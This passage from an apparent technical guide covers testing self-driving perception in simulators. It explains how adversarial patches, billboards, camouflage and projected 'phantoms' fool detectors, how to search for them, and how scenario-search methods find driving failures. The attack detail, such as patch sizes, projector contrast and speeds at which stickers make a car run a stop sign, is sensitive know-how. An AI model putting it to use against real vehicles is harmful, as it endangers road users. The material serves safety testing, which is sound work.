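### Matching the simulator to the purpose

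CARLA is the natural starting point for the stop-sign search because only a game engine can vary all four parameters by exact amounts. A splatted reconstruction of one real approach to a stop sign serves as a control. If the network detects the sign at 80 metres in the reconstruction but only at 50 metres in a CARLA copy of the same street on a clear day, the 30-metre difference comes from the simulator, and the tester should not attribute a similar loss to light fog.

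A near miss needs the opposite order, starting with a reconstruction, which preserves the scene that mattered. But other road users must be able to react. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4 Autonomous* (2026) reports Baidu's example of a software update that makes the car change lanes a second earlier. In a plain replay, the surrounding vehicles keep to their recorded paths, and the scene stops making sense. Waymo has shown a simulation that follows a real encounter with a wrong-way driver and then switches to generated frames, which lets the car take a different course but loses the checks described above.

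| Purpose | Where to start | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Weather sweep | Game engine, with fog converted to metres of visibility | Failures caused by artificial-looking frames; compare with a reconstruction in clear weather and with real recordings in fog |
| Object placement | Game engine; near a recorded path, a reconstruction with movable vehicles | In reconstructions, unrecorded sides of vehicles and fixed brake lights |
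| Texture attack | Game engine, with the pattern as the object's texture | In world models, loss of fine detail and lettering |
| Replay of a near miss | Reconstruction of the recording, with traffic that reacts | Departures of more than a few metres from the recorded path; continue those in a world model with artefact checks, or rebuild the scene in a game engine |

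## Placing patches, billboards and projections in the simulator

A game engine suits texture attacks because it renders the attacker's pattern together with the rest of the street. An adversarial artefact is a physical object or light pattern designed to mislead perception. It can be added to the scene as a surface texture, a separate object or extra light. This choice determines how weather and distance affect the artefact and which of the car's sensors register it.

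### Texture, object or light

The tester can add a sticker to the stop sign as a texture. In Unreal Engine, which CARLA runs on, this can be a decal, an image that the engine lays over an existing surface. The engine then tilts the sticker with the sign, hides it behind the branch and fades it in fog. By the earlier fog formula, a patch seen from 40 metres keeps only 30% of its contrast when visibility is 100 metres, so a difference of 200 steps between its light and dark parts shrinks to 60.

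Distance removes detail as well. An object of width L at distance D covers

s = f·L / D

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a sign 76 cm wide covers 19 pixels at 40 metres, and a 20 cm patch on it covers 5. The simulated camera therefore needs the resolution and focal length of the real one, or the network will see more or less of the pattern than it would on the road.

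At a steady speed, the car also records many more frames in which the sign looks small than frames in which it looks large. Wang and colleagues, whose printed stop signs were described earlier, derived that the number of frames at size s falls as 1/s². In the example, the car records as many frames between 40 and 20 metres from the sign as in the rest of the approach. Test images that sample these sizes evenly therefore give too much weight to close views.

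A billboard or a truck with a poster on its back is a physical object in the simulator, so its position, size and angle become semantic parameters, lidar detects it, and the car can hit it. Some artefacts move during the run. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians in CARLA carry patches meant to make a driving agent see a stop sign. Vehicle camouflage covers curved bodywork that is visible from every side, so the engine needs a texture for the whole body instead of a flat decal.

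A projector can cast the image of a person or a road sign onto a wall or the road, and security researchers call such an image a phantom. Suppose the projector adds 500 lux to the brightest parts of the picture. On a wall that street lamps light with 10 lux, those parts are 51 times as bright as the wall around them. On an overcast day with 10,000 lux, they are only 5% brighter. A decal cannot reproduce this change, because paint reflects a fixed share of the light that falls on it, so its contrast with the wall is the same by day and by night. The simulator therefore needs a light source that casts the image. It also needs a model of automatic exposure, since a camera set for a dark street may record the bright picture as a white blur. Lidar should register only the bare wall.

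A phantom's duration also matters because, with the tracker settings described earlier, four detections in a row start a track. At 20 frames per second, an image that lasts 0.2 seconds can therefore be enough to pass a false object to the planner.

### What pasting leaves out

Many tests skip the simulator and paste the pattern onto an image. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, measured how much this changes the result. They took 14,651 traffic signs from real street photographs and worked out how a patch would have looked on each. A perspective transform fits the patch to the sign's angle, and a second step adjusts its light:

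P′ = α·P + β

Here P is the patch's colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, α the contrast of the sign in the photograph, and β the brightness of its darkest parts. On a shaded sign with α = 0.4 and β = 0.05, a white area of the patch appears at 0.45, whereas simply pasting the patch would leave it at 1. To check the method, the researchers photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch. The perspective transform placed the patch's corners with about a third less error than only moving and scaling it.

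They then compared this benchmark with a common simpler test, which puts a standard drawing of a sign on a random background. The table shows how often a 25 × 25 cm patch made the detector miss or misread a sign that it had found without the patch.

| Detector | Drawn sign | Real sign, patch fitted and relit |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
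| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% |

Rendering does not explain the whole gap, because the researchers also made the patches for the simpler test from drawn signs. But when they switched off only the relighting step, the attacks succeeded more often, by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN. The two tests also produced different rankings of which types of sign were easiest to attack, so the simpler test's ranking isn't reliable either.

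Segmentation networks show the same pattern. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues optimised patches for a fixed place in the image and pasted them onto Cityscapes photographs. Compared with a random pattern of the same size (150 × 300 pixels), the patches lowered the overlap between predicted and true labels by 0.16 to 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three networks built for real-time use. Patches made the same way and attached to billboards in CARLA lowered it by at most 0.02. Patches optimised with the exact geometry of each billboard lowered it by 0.02 to 0.13 in CARLA.

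The researchers also printed a 1 × 2 metre poster and photographed it on a street. The poster changed the labels around it but not those far away, and its effect weakened with distance. The follow-up study, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022), likewise found that the effect often stays close to the patch. A billboard beside the road may therefore corrupt the labels of the pavement behind it but not those of the lane ahead. An average over the whole image cannot show this difference.

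### Ink, paper and control patches

A patch that the engine renders correctly can still have colours that no printer produces. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches cut the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed versions cut it only to 0.90. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed between the digital patch and the print, and the camera's readings also fluctuated over time under controlled conditions. A tester can reduce the colour error by photographing a printed sample under known light and using the measured colours as the texture.

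Physical tests often have too few samples to measure the gap between simulated and physical success rates. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tested patches on vehicles seen from above. The success rate was 12.1% in simulation, and the physical test with model cars could only show that the rate was no higher than 13.3%. At 95% confidence, 21 independent trials with no successes would give that bound. These results are compatible with no gap or a large one. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports that a patch for a bottle caused an error in each of four physical conditions. This shows that the effect can survive printing, but not how often it does.

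The aerial study also found that much of the success researchers commonly report for attacks on detectors would come from any object of the same size placed on the target. For example, a plain white square on a stop sign also covers some of its letters. Testers need control patches of the same size to separate the pattern's effect from the effect of covering the target. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which tests patches on the sides and backs of trucks in CARLA, uses grey, white and random-noise patches as controls in its tests on digital images.

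### Replaying a fixed artefact

The simplest way to use a simulated artefact is to fix its pattern and vary the scene, as Vassilev and colleagues did with the altered signs in their scenarios. This can show, for example, whether a known sticker does more harm in fog than in clear air. It works with any simulator because it needs only finished images or runs.

*CARLA-GEAR*, by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, automates patch testing for nine billboard scenes and one scene with a patch on the back of a truck. For each scene, it renders one set of 50 test images with an optimised patch, one with a random patch and one with no patch, all from the same random seed. The cars and pedestrians are in the same places in all three sets, so any difference in the network's output comes from the patch. Each set takes about eight minutes.

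The effect of the patches hardly varied between five of CARLA's weather presets. But the developers had excluded night, fog, heavy rain and puddles because the networks had not been trained on such images. The finding therefore does not apply to the stop sign in fog. The tool also handles only flat patches, so camouflage and projections need separate work.

Replays are also limited because patches optimised against one segmentation network have little effect on others, according to *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025). If the car does not react to a patch made for a different network, the tester learns little about whether an attacker who can study the car's own network could fool it.

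### Searching over the artefact and the scene together

To find the worst artefact, the search has to change the pattern as well as the scene. The efficient way to change a pattern is to follow gradients, as PGD does. By the chain rule, the effect of a patch value a on the network's error E is

∂E/∂a = ∂E/∂I · ∂I/∂a

where I is the camera image. The network supplies the first factor. The second is the effect of the patch on the image, and an ordinary game engine returns the image without it. The tester could estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time, but a patch of 150 × 300 pixels has 135,000 colour values. At 30 seconds a run, a single step would take 47 days.

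Searches that treat the simulator as a black box use artefacts with few parameters. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) tests networks that drive directly from camera images by painting black lines on the road in CARLA. Two lines, each with a position and an angle, have four parameters. A coarse grid over them would need 12,960 runs of 20 to 40 seconds, or three to six days for one scenario on one simulator, so the paper uses an optimiser that learns from earlier runs.

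The search worked better when it maximised the absolute difference between the steering with and without the lines than when it maximised the sum of the steering angles. A car that swerves and then corrects itself steers both ways, so its sum can look like that of an uneventful run. On right turns, 95.2% of the 600 runs the optimiser chose using the difference ended in a collision, compared with 9.5% using the sum. On a straight road only 7.5% did, partly because the network had learned to recover from a displaced position. Because the search looked for crashes, these percentages do not estimate how often road markings cause them.

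Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, replaced the engine with an approximation that has gradients. They ran CARLA 61 times per scenario to record frames of the unmodified road and to learn where each point of a painted pattern would appear in them and how its colour would change. For a single pattern, the approximate frame is

I = (1 − V)·I₀ + V·(C·x + b)

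where I₀ is the recorded frame, V is 1 where the pattern covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere, x is the paint's colour, and C and b describe how the camera records it. Every step is differentiable or nearly so, which lets the search follow gradients back to the pattern's shape and colour. It took up to 2.5 hours per scenario, compared with 7 to 25 hours for the earlier optimiser, which called the simulator 1,000 times.

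The gradient method's advantage over the black-box method grew with the number of parameters. With one rectangle on the road (seven parameters), both methods pushed the car off its path by about the same amount, 0.89 against 0.85 on the paper's scale. With five rectangles (35 parameters), the gradient method reached 1.33 and the black-box method 0.84.

Even when the images are differentiable, the whole drive is not, because the car's steering changes the later frames. The researchers therefore optimised over three recorded drives, two of them with small disturbances to the left and right. With five rectangles, the average penalty for crashes and lane violations was 6.65, compared with 4.17 when they optimised over a single drive. They optimised the patterns for a clear noon, and the penalty fell to 5.87 when they replayed them under cloud, 5.26 in rain and 4.37 at sunset. A joint search should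 include several kinds of weather from the start, or it will find artefacts that work best in one.

A learned renderer extends the approach to shapes and lighting that a simple formula cannot describe. *RAUCA* (2024) trains one on CARLA images of vehicles in 16 weather conditions, uses it to design camouflage, and tests the camouflage in 16 other conditions, including a dust storm, and on printed 1:12 model cars. The splatted reconstructions described earlier are also differentiable, since they are trained with gradients. But a search can exploit errors in any approximate renderer, so the tester should import each pattern the search finds into the full simulator and count only the failures that recur there.

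### When the car stops anyway

A patch that fools the detector may have no effect on how the car drives, as Wang and colleagues showed in tests with stop signs. One of their attacks on the YOLOv3 detector lowered the share of frames in which it detected the sign from 80.1% to 38.2% at 20 to 25 metres. At 15 to 20 metres, the last stretch before a car at 30 mph had to brake, the share fell only from 100% to 90.4%.

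Because the tracker deletes a track only after six misses in a row, the chance of losing a sign does not rise in proportion to the share of missed frames. If the detector misses each frame independently with probability p, the chance that it misses a given six in a row is p⁶, which is 1.6% for p = 0.5, 5.2% for p = 0.61 and 89% for p = 0.98. An attack can therefore hide the sign in more than half the frames and rarely cause the car to lose it, but a further increase in the miss rate at the right distance can make that loss likely.

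That distance depends on speed. The redesigned attack made the car run the sign in every run at 35 mph, in eight of ten at 30 mph and in none at 25 mph. The car's braking rate and object tracker also matter. At 35 mph, the original version of that attack caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s². When the car braked at 3.4 m/s², the attack caused violations in two of ten runs with Apollo's tracker and in five of ten with Autoware.AI's tracker, which drops a track after five misses. A software update that makes braking more comfortable could therefore make a previously harmless sticker dangerous.

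A published T-shirt pattern meant to hide a pedestrian affected the car without a redesign, leading to collisions in 47% of runs on average across three detectors and three speeds. It worked well at the distances where the car had to brake. But the researchers placed the pattern digitally on video frames instead of printing it, and the *REAP* results suggest that such placement can exaggerate an attack unless it reproduces the lighting.

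The stop-sign runs needed no rendered patches, because the simulator only dropped detections at random at the measured rates. Random drops probably produce too few long runs of missed detections, because neighbouring frames share the same angle and light and tend to fail together. A tester who has video of the printed signs can replay the recorded sequence of detections and misses instead.

### When no attack succeeds

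An attack may fail only because it is weak. Hingun and colleagues were surprised by how well their adversarially trained detectors resisted, so they tried a stronger attack, with a separate patch for each sign instead of one for each type. The success rate rose from 5.1% to 16.0% on Faster R-CNN, from 17.7% to 28.2% on YOLOF and from 0.1% to 2.7% on DINO. The stronger attack bounds only what their own algorithm can find, though they call it an upper bound, and they ask for further research before anyone relies on the result. In one test the adversarially trained DINO missed 9.4% of unpatched signs but only 1.8% of patched ones. They suspect that it had overfitted to certain patches, so it is unclear how it would respond to other kinds.

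A positive control helps tell a robust network from a broken test. The tester runs the same procedure on a network known to be vulnerable, or enlarges the patch until the attack works. Against the ordinary Faster R-CNN, the attack's success rate rose from 39.2% with the smallest patch to 56.1% with one twice the size and 82.0% with two patches of that larger size. If a patch that covers much of the sign has no more effect than a grey one, the cause may be a blurred texture or a mistake in the gradient code. If the network has a defence that masks suspicious areas, the attack must take it into account, but the published tests with *CARLA-GEAR* did not do this.

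A report of a negative result should give the patch size, the scenes, the algorithm and its computing budget, and whether the algorithm had access to the network's weights. It should also give the detection rate at each distance alongside the closed-loop outcome. If the car stopped because the detector kept finding the sign, the result will probably hold with a different planner. If it stopped because the tracker kept the sign through long gaps in detection, the tester has to repeat the runs whenever the tracker, the braking or the approach speed changes.

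## Searching for counterexamples

A closed-loop run in a game-engine simulator takes about 30 seconds, so one machine completes roughly 1,000 runs overnight. The search method determines which settings those runs test. The best method depends mainly on how many parameters the tester varies and on whether the satisfaction value falls gradually towards a failure or drops abruptly.

### Grids, random draws and Halton points

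A grid tries every combination of a few values per parameter. It is easy to explain and repeat, and it shows the effect of one parameter with the others held fixed. Vassilev and colleagues used a grid for their 972 stop-sign scenarios. However, each added parameter multiplies the number of runs. Ten values each for fog, sun height and branch position, combined with three kinds of paint, make 3,000 runs, or 25 hours. Adding ten distances between sign and lane makes 30,000 runs, or ten days. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) describes a rear-end crash by only four numbers (two speeds, the gap and the braking of the car in front) and still has 60,480 combinations.

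Random sampling tries many more values of each parameter than a grid with the same number of scenes. A grid with ten fog densities from 0 to 60 includes 40 and 46.7 but nothing in between. If the network fails only between 41 and 43, the grid misses the failure, while about 100 of 3,000 random draws land in that band. Random draws are also independent, which the bound from zero failures requires, but they bunch up in some places and leave gaps in others.

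A Halton sequence fills the gaps more evenly. To get the fog value for run n, the program writes n in base 2 and puts its digits in reverse order after the point. Runs 1 to 4 then use 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8 of the range. The program does the same for the sun in base 3, which gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9 and 4/9. In the stop-sign example, the first four settings are fog densities of 30, 15, 45 and 7.5 with the sun at 13.3, 26.7, 4.4 and 17.8 degrees. The tester can stop at any time and still have covered the whole space fairly evenly, whereas a half-finished grid may have missed half the range of one parameter.

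### A cross-entropy update, step by step

The cross-entropy method starts with a probability distribution over the settings and moves it towards those that came closest to failure. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) splits each round into two steps. The program draws a batch of settings from the current distribution and simulates them, then refits the distribution to the few closest to failure, usually the top 1% to 10%.

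In this example with invented figures, the tester searches over fog (0 to 60) and sun height (0 to 40 degrees) and divides each range into five equal buckets, each with a probability of 0.2. The satisfaction value is again the detection distance minus the 25.8-metre stopping distance. The program simulates 50 settings and keeps the five with the lowest values.

| Fog density | Sun height | First detection | Satisfaction value |
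|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 6° | 21.8 m | −4.0 |
| 52 | 3° | 24.3 m | −1.5 |
| 55 | 12° | 26.4 m | 0.6 |
| 45 | 5° | 27.8 m | 2.0 |
| 49 | 18° | 28.9 m | 3.1 |

Four of the five runs have a fog density in the top bucket (48 to 60) and one in the bucket below. Three have the sun in the lowest bucket (0 to 8 degrees) and one in each of the next two. The program then updates each bucket with

new probability = 0.7 · (share of the five runs) + 0.3 · (old probability)

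| | Lowest fifth of range | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog: share of the five runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Fog: new probability | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Sun: share of the five runs | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sun: new probability | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The chance of drawing both the thickest fog and the lowest sun rises from 0.2 · 0.2 = 4% to 0.62 · 0.48 = 30%. About 15 of the next 50 runs will test this combination, compared with two of the first 50. If the five best runs of the second round all use it, the chance rises to 75%. Without the old probabilities in the update, three of the fog buckets would drop to zero probability after one round, and the search could never return to them.

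The method needs very little computation between runs and works quickly when failures lie in one region. It does badly with two regions because it learns each parameter separately. Suppose the network fails in thick fog under a high sun and in clear air under a low sun. The method learns to favor both thick fog and clear air, and both high and low sun, so about half its draws combine thick fog with a low sun or clear air with a high sun, where the network doesn't fail.

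VerifAI's version learns only from failures, so if the first 200 runs all pass, its distribution doesn't change. To avoid this, the tester can subtract, say, 5 metres from the value sent to the sampler, so that the search treats narrow passes as failures. The monitor still uses the true value to decide whether each run passed.

### Balancing known failures against untested settings

A bandit sampler also divides each range into buckets, but it gives credit to buckets it has rarely tried. Viswanadha and colleagues added one to VerifAI. For each parameter, it picks the bucket with the highest

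Q = c + √(2 · ln t / T)

where c is the share of counterexamples among the runs in that bucket, T the number of those runs and t the number of runs so far. After 100 runs, suppose that one fog bucket has had 40 runs with 20 counterexamples and another has had five runs with none. Their scores are 0.98 and 1.36, so the sampler tries the second bucket next, although nothing has failed there yet. If the next five runs in it also pass, its score drops to 0.96 and the sampler returns to the first. On seven driving scenarios, this sampler found only slightly fewer counterexamples than cross-entropy and spread them more widely.

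The sampler also handles several ranked properties at once. It keeps a list of the worst combinations of violations found so far, as ranked by the rulebook, and counts how often each bucket led to them. When a run violates a worse combination, the sampler deletes the combinations that this one outranks, along with their counts. After that, only the more serious violations count in a bucket's favor. In the crossroads search described earlier, this gradually led to runs that broke all five distance requirements.

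Bayesian optimisation suits searches with few parameters and slow runs. After each run, the program fits a statistical model to all the results, and the model predicts a satisfaction value m, with uncertainty s, for any untested setting. A common rule is to run the setting with the lowest m − 2s next. This rule picks a setting with a predicted value of 8 ± 4 metres before one with 3 ± 0.5 metres, because the first could be a failure. Boloor and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation for their painted lines. The model usually assumes that similar settings give similar results, so it works poorly if a small change in the settings makes the network stop detecting the sign. Fitting it also becomes slow after a few thousand runs.

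Active search doesn't always find more failures. *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI* (Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues, 2021) tested Apollo 6.0 in ten scenarios, such as following a car or turning across traffic. The researchers ran each scenario for 30 minutes with Halton sampling and 30 minutes with the bandit sampler, which gave 51 to 76 runs per search. When an oncoming car drifted into Apollo's lane, 47 of 53 bandit runs broke the 5-metre distance rule, compared with 30 of 76 Halton runs. In most other scenarios the two samplers found similar numbers of violations, which the researchers think is because violations were spread roughly evenly over the search space.

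The bandit sampler also left larger gaps than Halton sampling. The researchers measured the gaps by the smallest radius at which balls around all the tested settings cover the whole space. This radius was larger for the bandit sampler in all eight scenarios where they computed it, and in the drifting-car scenario it was 50, compared with 0.9 for Halton sampling. Halton sampling is therefore a sensible default with only about 50 runs.

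Some of the violations came from the test set-up. In some runs, Apollo never received its route and stayed near the start, which the researchers caught only because they also required the car to move at least 11 metres. In the parking scenario, all 103 runs broke the distance rule. A car that parks between others can hardly keep its centre 5 metres from theirs, so we learn little about Apollo from that result.

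### Genetic search and simulated annealing

Genetic search keeps a population of scene settings, often 10 to 100. The program simulates them all and favours those with the lowest satisfaction values as parents. It combines parameters from two parents, makes small random changes, simulates the offspring and keeps the best for the next round. For example, a setting with thick fog and a high sun can combine with one that has thin fog and a low sun to give thick fog and a low sun. Unlike the basic cross-entropy method, genetic search can keep several separate failure regions in its population for a while. But it has more options to tune, and the settings in a small population tend to become alike.

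Simulated annealing changes one setting of the scene at each step. It always accepts a change that makes the scene more dangerous, which lowers the value being minimized. It accepts a change that raises this value by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls during the search. For Δ = 0.5, this probability is 61% at T = 1 and 0.7% at T = 0.1. Accepting safer scenes early on helps the search leave regions with only minor failures.

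Zhou compared such methods on Apollo 7.0 in the rear-end scenarios, with a budget of 11,000 tests for each method. Random testing produced crashes in 4.4% of the scenarios it tested, genetic search in 13.5% and a new variant of simulated annealing in 23.0%. The new method keeps a list of tested scenarios and moves to the nearest untested ones, so it does not repeat tests. The tests took place in clear daylight on a dry road, so the methods may rank differently for perception failures.

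### Choosing a disturbance at every time step

The methods described so far choose a handful of numbers before a run starts. Some disturbances change during the run, such as the error in perception's estimate of another car's position. With four error values at each of 24 time steps, a search must choose 96 numbers, which is far too many for buckets or a grid.

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures with a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step, the agent observes the traffic and picks a disturbance. It receives more reward for likelier disturbances and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Over many runs, it learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as likely as possible. Because it looks for the single most rewarding strategy, it tends to find one kind of failure and repeat it.

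Diffusion-based failure sampling trains the type of generative model that also makes images. The model starts from random noise and turns it, step by step, into a sequence of disturbances that should produce a requested satisfaction value. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train it in rounds:

1. The model generates disturbance sequences, and the simulator runs them.
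2. The program ranks the runs and sets a new threshold, for example the value that the worst 30% fall below.
3. It retrains the model on all runs so far that fall below the threshold.
4. It repeats this until the threshold reaches failure.

One study tested diffusion sampling on an F-16 autopilot that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground, with 1,200 disturbance values per run. It compared the generated failures with 1,000 failures from ordinary random simulation and measured coverage, the share of these reference failures that had a generated one nearby. Diffusion sampling reached 98%, cross-entropy 34% and adaptive stress testing 0.2%. On a simulated moon lander, 91% of the runs from adaptive stress testing failed, compared with 67% for diffusion sampling, but adaptive stress testing had 3% coverage and diffusion sampling had 88%.

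Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found a similar pattern for a car with a noisy sensor at a crossroads. In the scenario where collisions were rarest, random simulation produced 1,028 collisions in 707 million runs. The cross-entropy method found none, while 21% of the diffusion model's samples were collisions. When the other car came from the north, cross-entropy produced collisions more often than the diffusion model (1.3% of runs compared with 0.5%) but covered only about half as many kinds of collision.

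These results came from very fast simulators. The F-16 search used 100,000 runs, which would take five weeks at 30 seconds each. The stop-sign example has four fixed parameters, so cross-entropy or Bayesian optimisation is a better fit.

### A commercial truck planner

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simple driving programs. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Stanford and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics tried both methods on a commercial truck planner. In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At each time step, the search added an error to the car's position before the planner received it, without running a perception network.

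The researchers drew the errors from a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread that grows with distance:

σₓ = 0.02·x + 1 and σᵧ = 0.00625·y + 0.2

where x is the distance ahead and y the distance to the side, in metres. For a car 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres. With this noise, a standard textbook model of a driver collided in 40.1% of randomly simulated runs. The commercial planner didn't collide at all.

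| Method | Runs after training | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | about 3% | −1,491 |

The log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of the noise's probability density at each step, so a lower total means less likely noise. In natural logarithms, a gap of 1,380 is a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹. Part of the gap may be due to how long the runs lasted, since the sum stops at the collision, but the noise from adaptive stress testing was clearly far less plausible.

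This is largely because the agent lost at least 5,000 points for a run without a collision, so even extremely unlikely noise was worth using if it caused one. The collisions also resembled one another. A leftward error in the other vehicle's position was enough to cause a collision, but the agent typically added a rightward error first, which had no benefit. The researchers identified this pattern with a principal-component analysis, which reduces many noise sequences to a few typical shapes.

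Diffusion sampling caused nine collisions and ten near misses, and these were more varied. Four of the collisions could have been avoided only by braking harder than 7 m/s², which the truck could not do. The other five were the planner's fault. The researchers consider the noise in these collisions about as likely as ordinary random noise. That comparison is somewhat generous, because the totals for random simulation cover the whole run, while those for collisions cover only the part before impact.

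The percentages in the table are not crash rates. The 94.6% is the success rate of an agent trained to cause collisions, and it depends on the training. In preliminary tests with the same truck, changing only the agent's learning rate, which controls how fast it adapts, moved the share of collisions from 96% to 3%. The 3% share of collisions among samples from a model trained to produce them mostly reflects how well the training worked. Converting that share into a crash probability would require importance weights, which correct for the deliberate oversampling of failures.

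Random simulation found no collisions, but this only shows, at 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below 0.15% for this cut-in and this noise. The researchers chose the noise model as an upper limit on sensor error, rather than measuring a real sensor, and argue that a sensor within the limit should be at least as safe. This holds only if real errors are as short-lived as the simulated ones. Suppose a detector places a car half a metre too far left for 20 steps in a row. With a sideways standard deviation of 0.2 metres and independent errors, the chance of errors at least that large in all 20 steps is about 10⁻⁴⁴. A real detector that misjudges a vehicle's width could easily make such an error. A tester who has recordings of the detector should fit the noise model to them, including how long errors last.

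### Getting more runs from the same budget

The simplest way to speed up a search is to run several simulators at once. Viswanadha and colleagues ran five copies of CARLA from one VerifAI search and completed 2.7 to 5 times as many simulations in 30 minutes. Passive samplers work just as well in parallel, but an active sampler has to choose several settings before the results of the current ones are available. This matters little with five copies but more with a hundred.

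Another way is to use a simulator that needs less compute for most of the runs. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, combine a detailed simulator with a simple one that skips the sensors and uses a basic model of how the car moves. They first ran 592 scenarios in both and trained a classifier to predict whether the two would agree on pass or fail. During a genetic search, the program runs a scenario in the simple simulator if the classifier is more than 80% confident that the two will agree, and otherwise in the detailed one.

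The researchers compared this with a search that used only the detailed simulator and one that also used a surrogate, a model that predicts the satisfaction value and skips runs whose outcome seems certain. The table shows the average number of failures the detailed simulator confirmed per search, over six searches of equal time.

| Test | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
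| Braking for a pedestrian (Autoware Mini) | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in (Autoware Mini) | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change (FrenetiX) | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion also needed 31% fewer runs in the detailed simulator. The paper credits the classifier for the gains, but its figures suggest that most of them come from adding a simulator that takes less compute. Choosing between the simulators at random found only about a fifth fewer failures than SimFusion. For the two Autoware tests, that implies about 180 failures per search with random choice, compared with about 100 for the detailed simulator alone.

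The simple simulator also misses some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in it, 20% of those in the pedestrian test and 16% of those in the lane-change test failed in the detailed simulator. Missing some failures is acceptable when a tester is searching for them, but not when arguing that there are none.

The simple simulator doesn't help much in a perception search, because it gives the car the true positions of objects and never renders fog. The low-compute stage must include the perception network. For example, it could use open-loop runs, leaving closed-loop tests for settings with a small margin. Another option is to lower the simulator's frame rate, as the MFBO-Drive method does for some of its runs, but this also changes the tracker's behaviour. At 10 frames per second instead of 20, a car at 30 mph travels 5.4 metres rather than 2.7 during the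 four detections needed to start a track.

### How a search goes wrong

A search can keep adding counterexamples without finding new kinds of failure. After a few rounds of cross-entropy, the error table may contain 300 rows with fog between 55 and 60 and the sun below 5 degrees, all showing the same failure. The tester should group similar rows and count the groups, as Sorokin and colleagues did with a clustering program. In the pedestrian test, SimFusion found 94% of all the groups, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator alone, but its failures were less evenly spread among them.

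If new counterexamples keep falling in the same group, the search has narrowed to one failure mode. The tester can restart it with a different random seed, exclude the region already mapped, or penalize settings close to known failures. Reserving a fifth of the runs for Halton points also guards against this, because those runs continue to test the rest of the space whatever the active sampler does.

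Simulators can also give different results for the same setting. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA between repeated tests with the same starting conditions. Physics calculations, rendering and programs running at the same time can all contribute, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026). Estimates of how often this changes the result differ widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially affected. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) puts the share at 1% to 5% in its own tests. The tester should therefore measure the variation before the search by running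 one setting 20 times and comparing the car's paths.

A search makes this variation a bigger problem because it seeks out the lowest values. Suppose 1,000 settings each pass by an average of 3 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre between runs. About one of them will appear to fail by chance, and an active sampler will then run more tests near it. Rerunning each counterexample ten times exposes most of these false failures. The tester should also rerun narrow passes, since a setting that fails in 30% of runs has a 70% chance of passing a single one.

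The 2022 study discarded tests with inconsistent results. This is reasonable if the simulator causes the variation, but some driving systems are themselves inconsistent, for example because the planner samples paths at random. Discarding those tests could hide a serious fault, such as a car ignoring a stop sign in three runs out of ten. To tell the two causes apart, the tester can feed the same recorded frames to the system several times. If its outputs are identical, the variation probably comes from the simulator. A second simulator also helps. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) starts from the idea that results on which two simulators agree are less likely to be flaky.

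A failure that repeats perfectly can still come from a rendering bug, and an active sampler will concentrate on such a bug just as it does on a generator's artefacts. For example, if the engine wrongly draws the sign's face black whenever the sun is below 2 degrees, the images from the first 20 counterexamples will usually show it. The tester then has to fix the bug or raise the lower limit for the sun, which would leave angles below 2 degrees untested.

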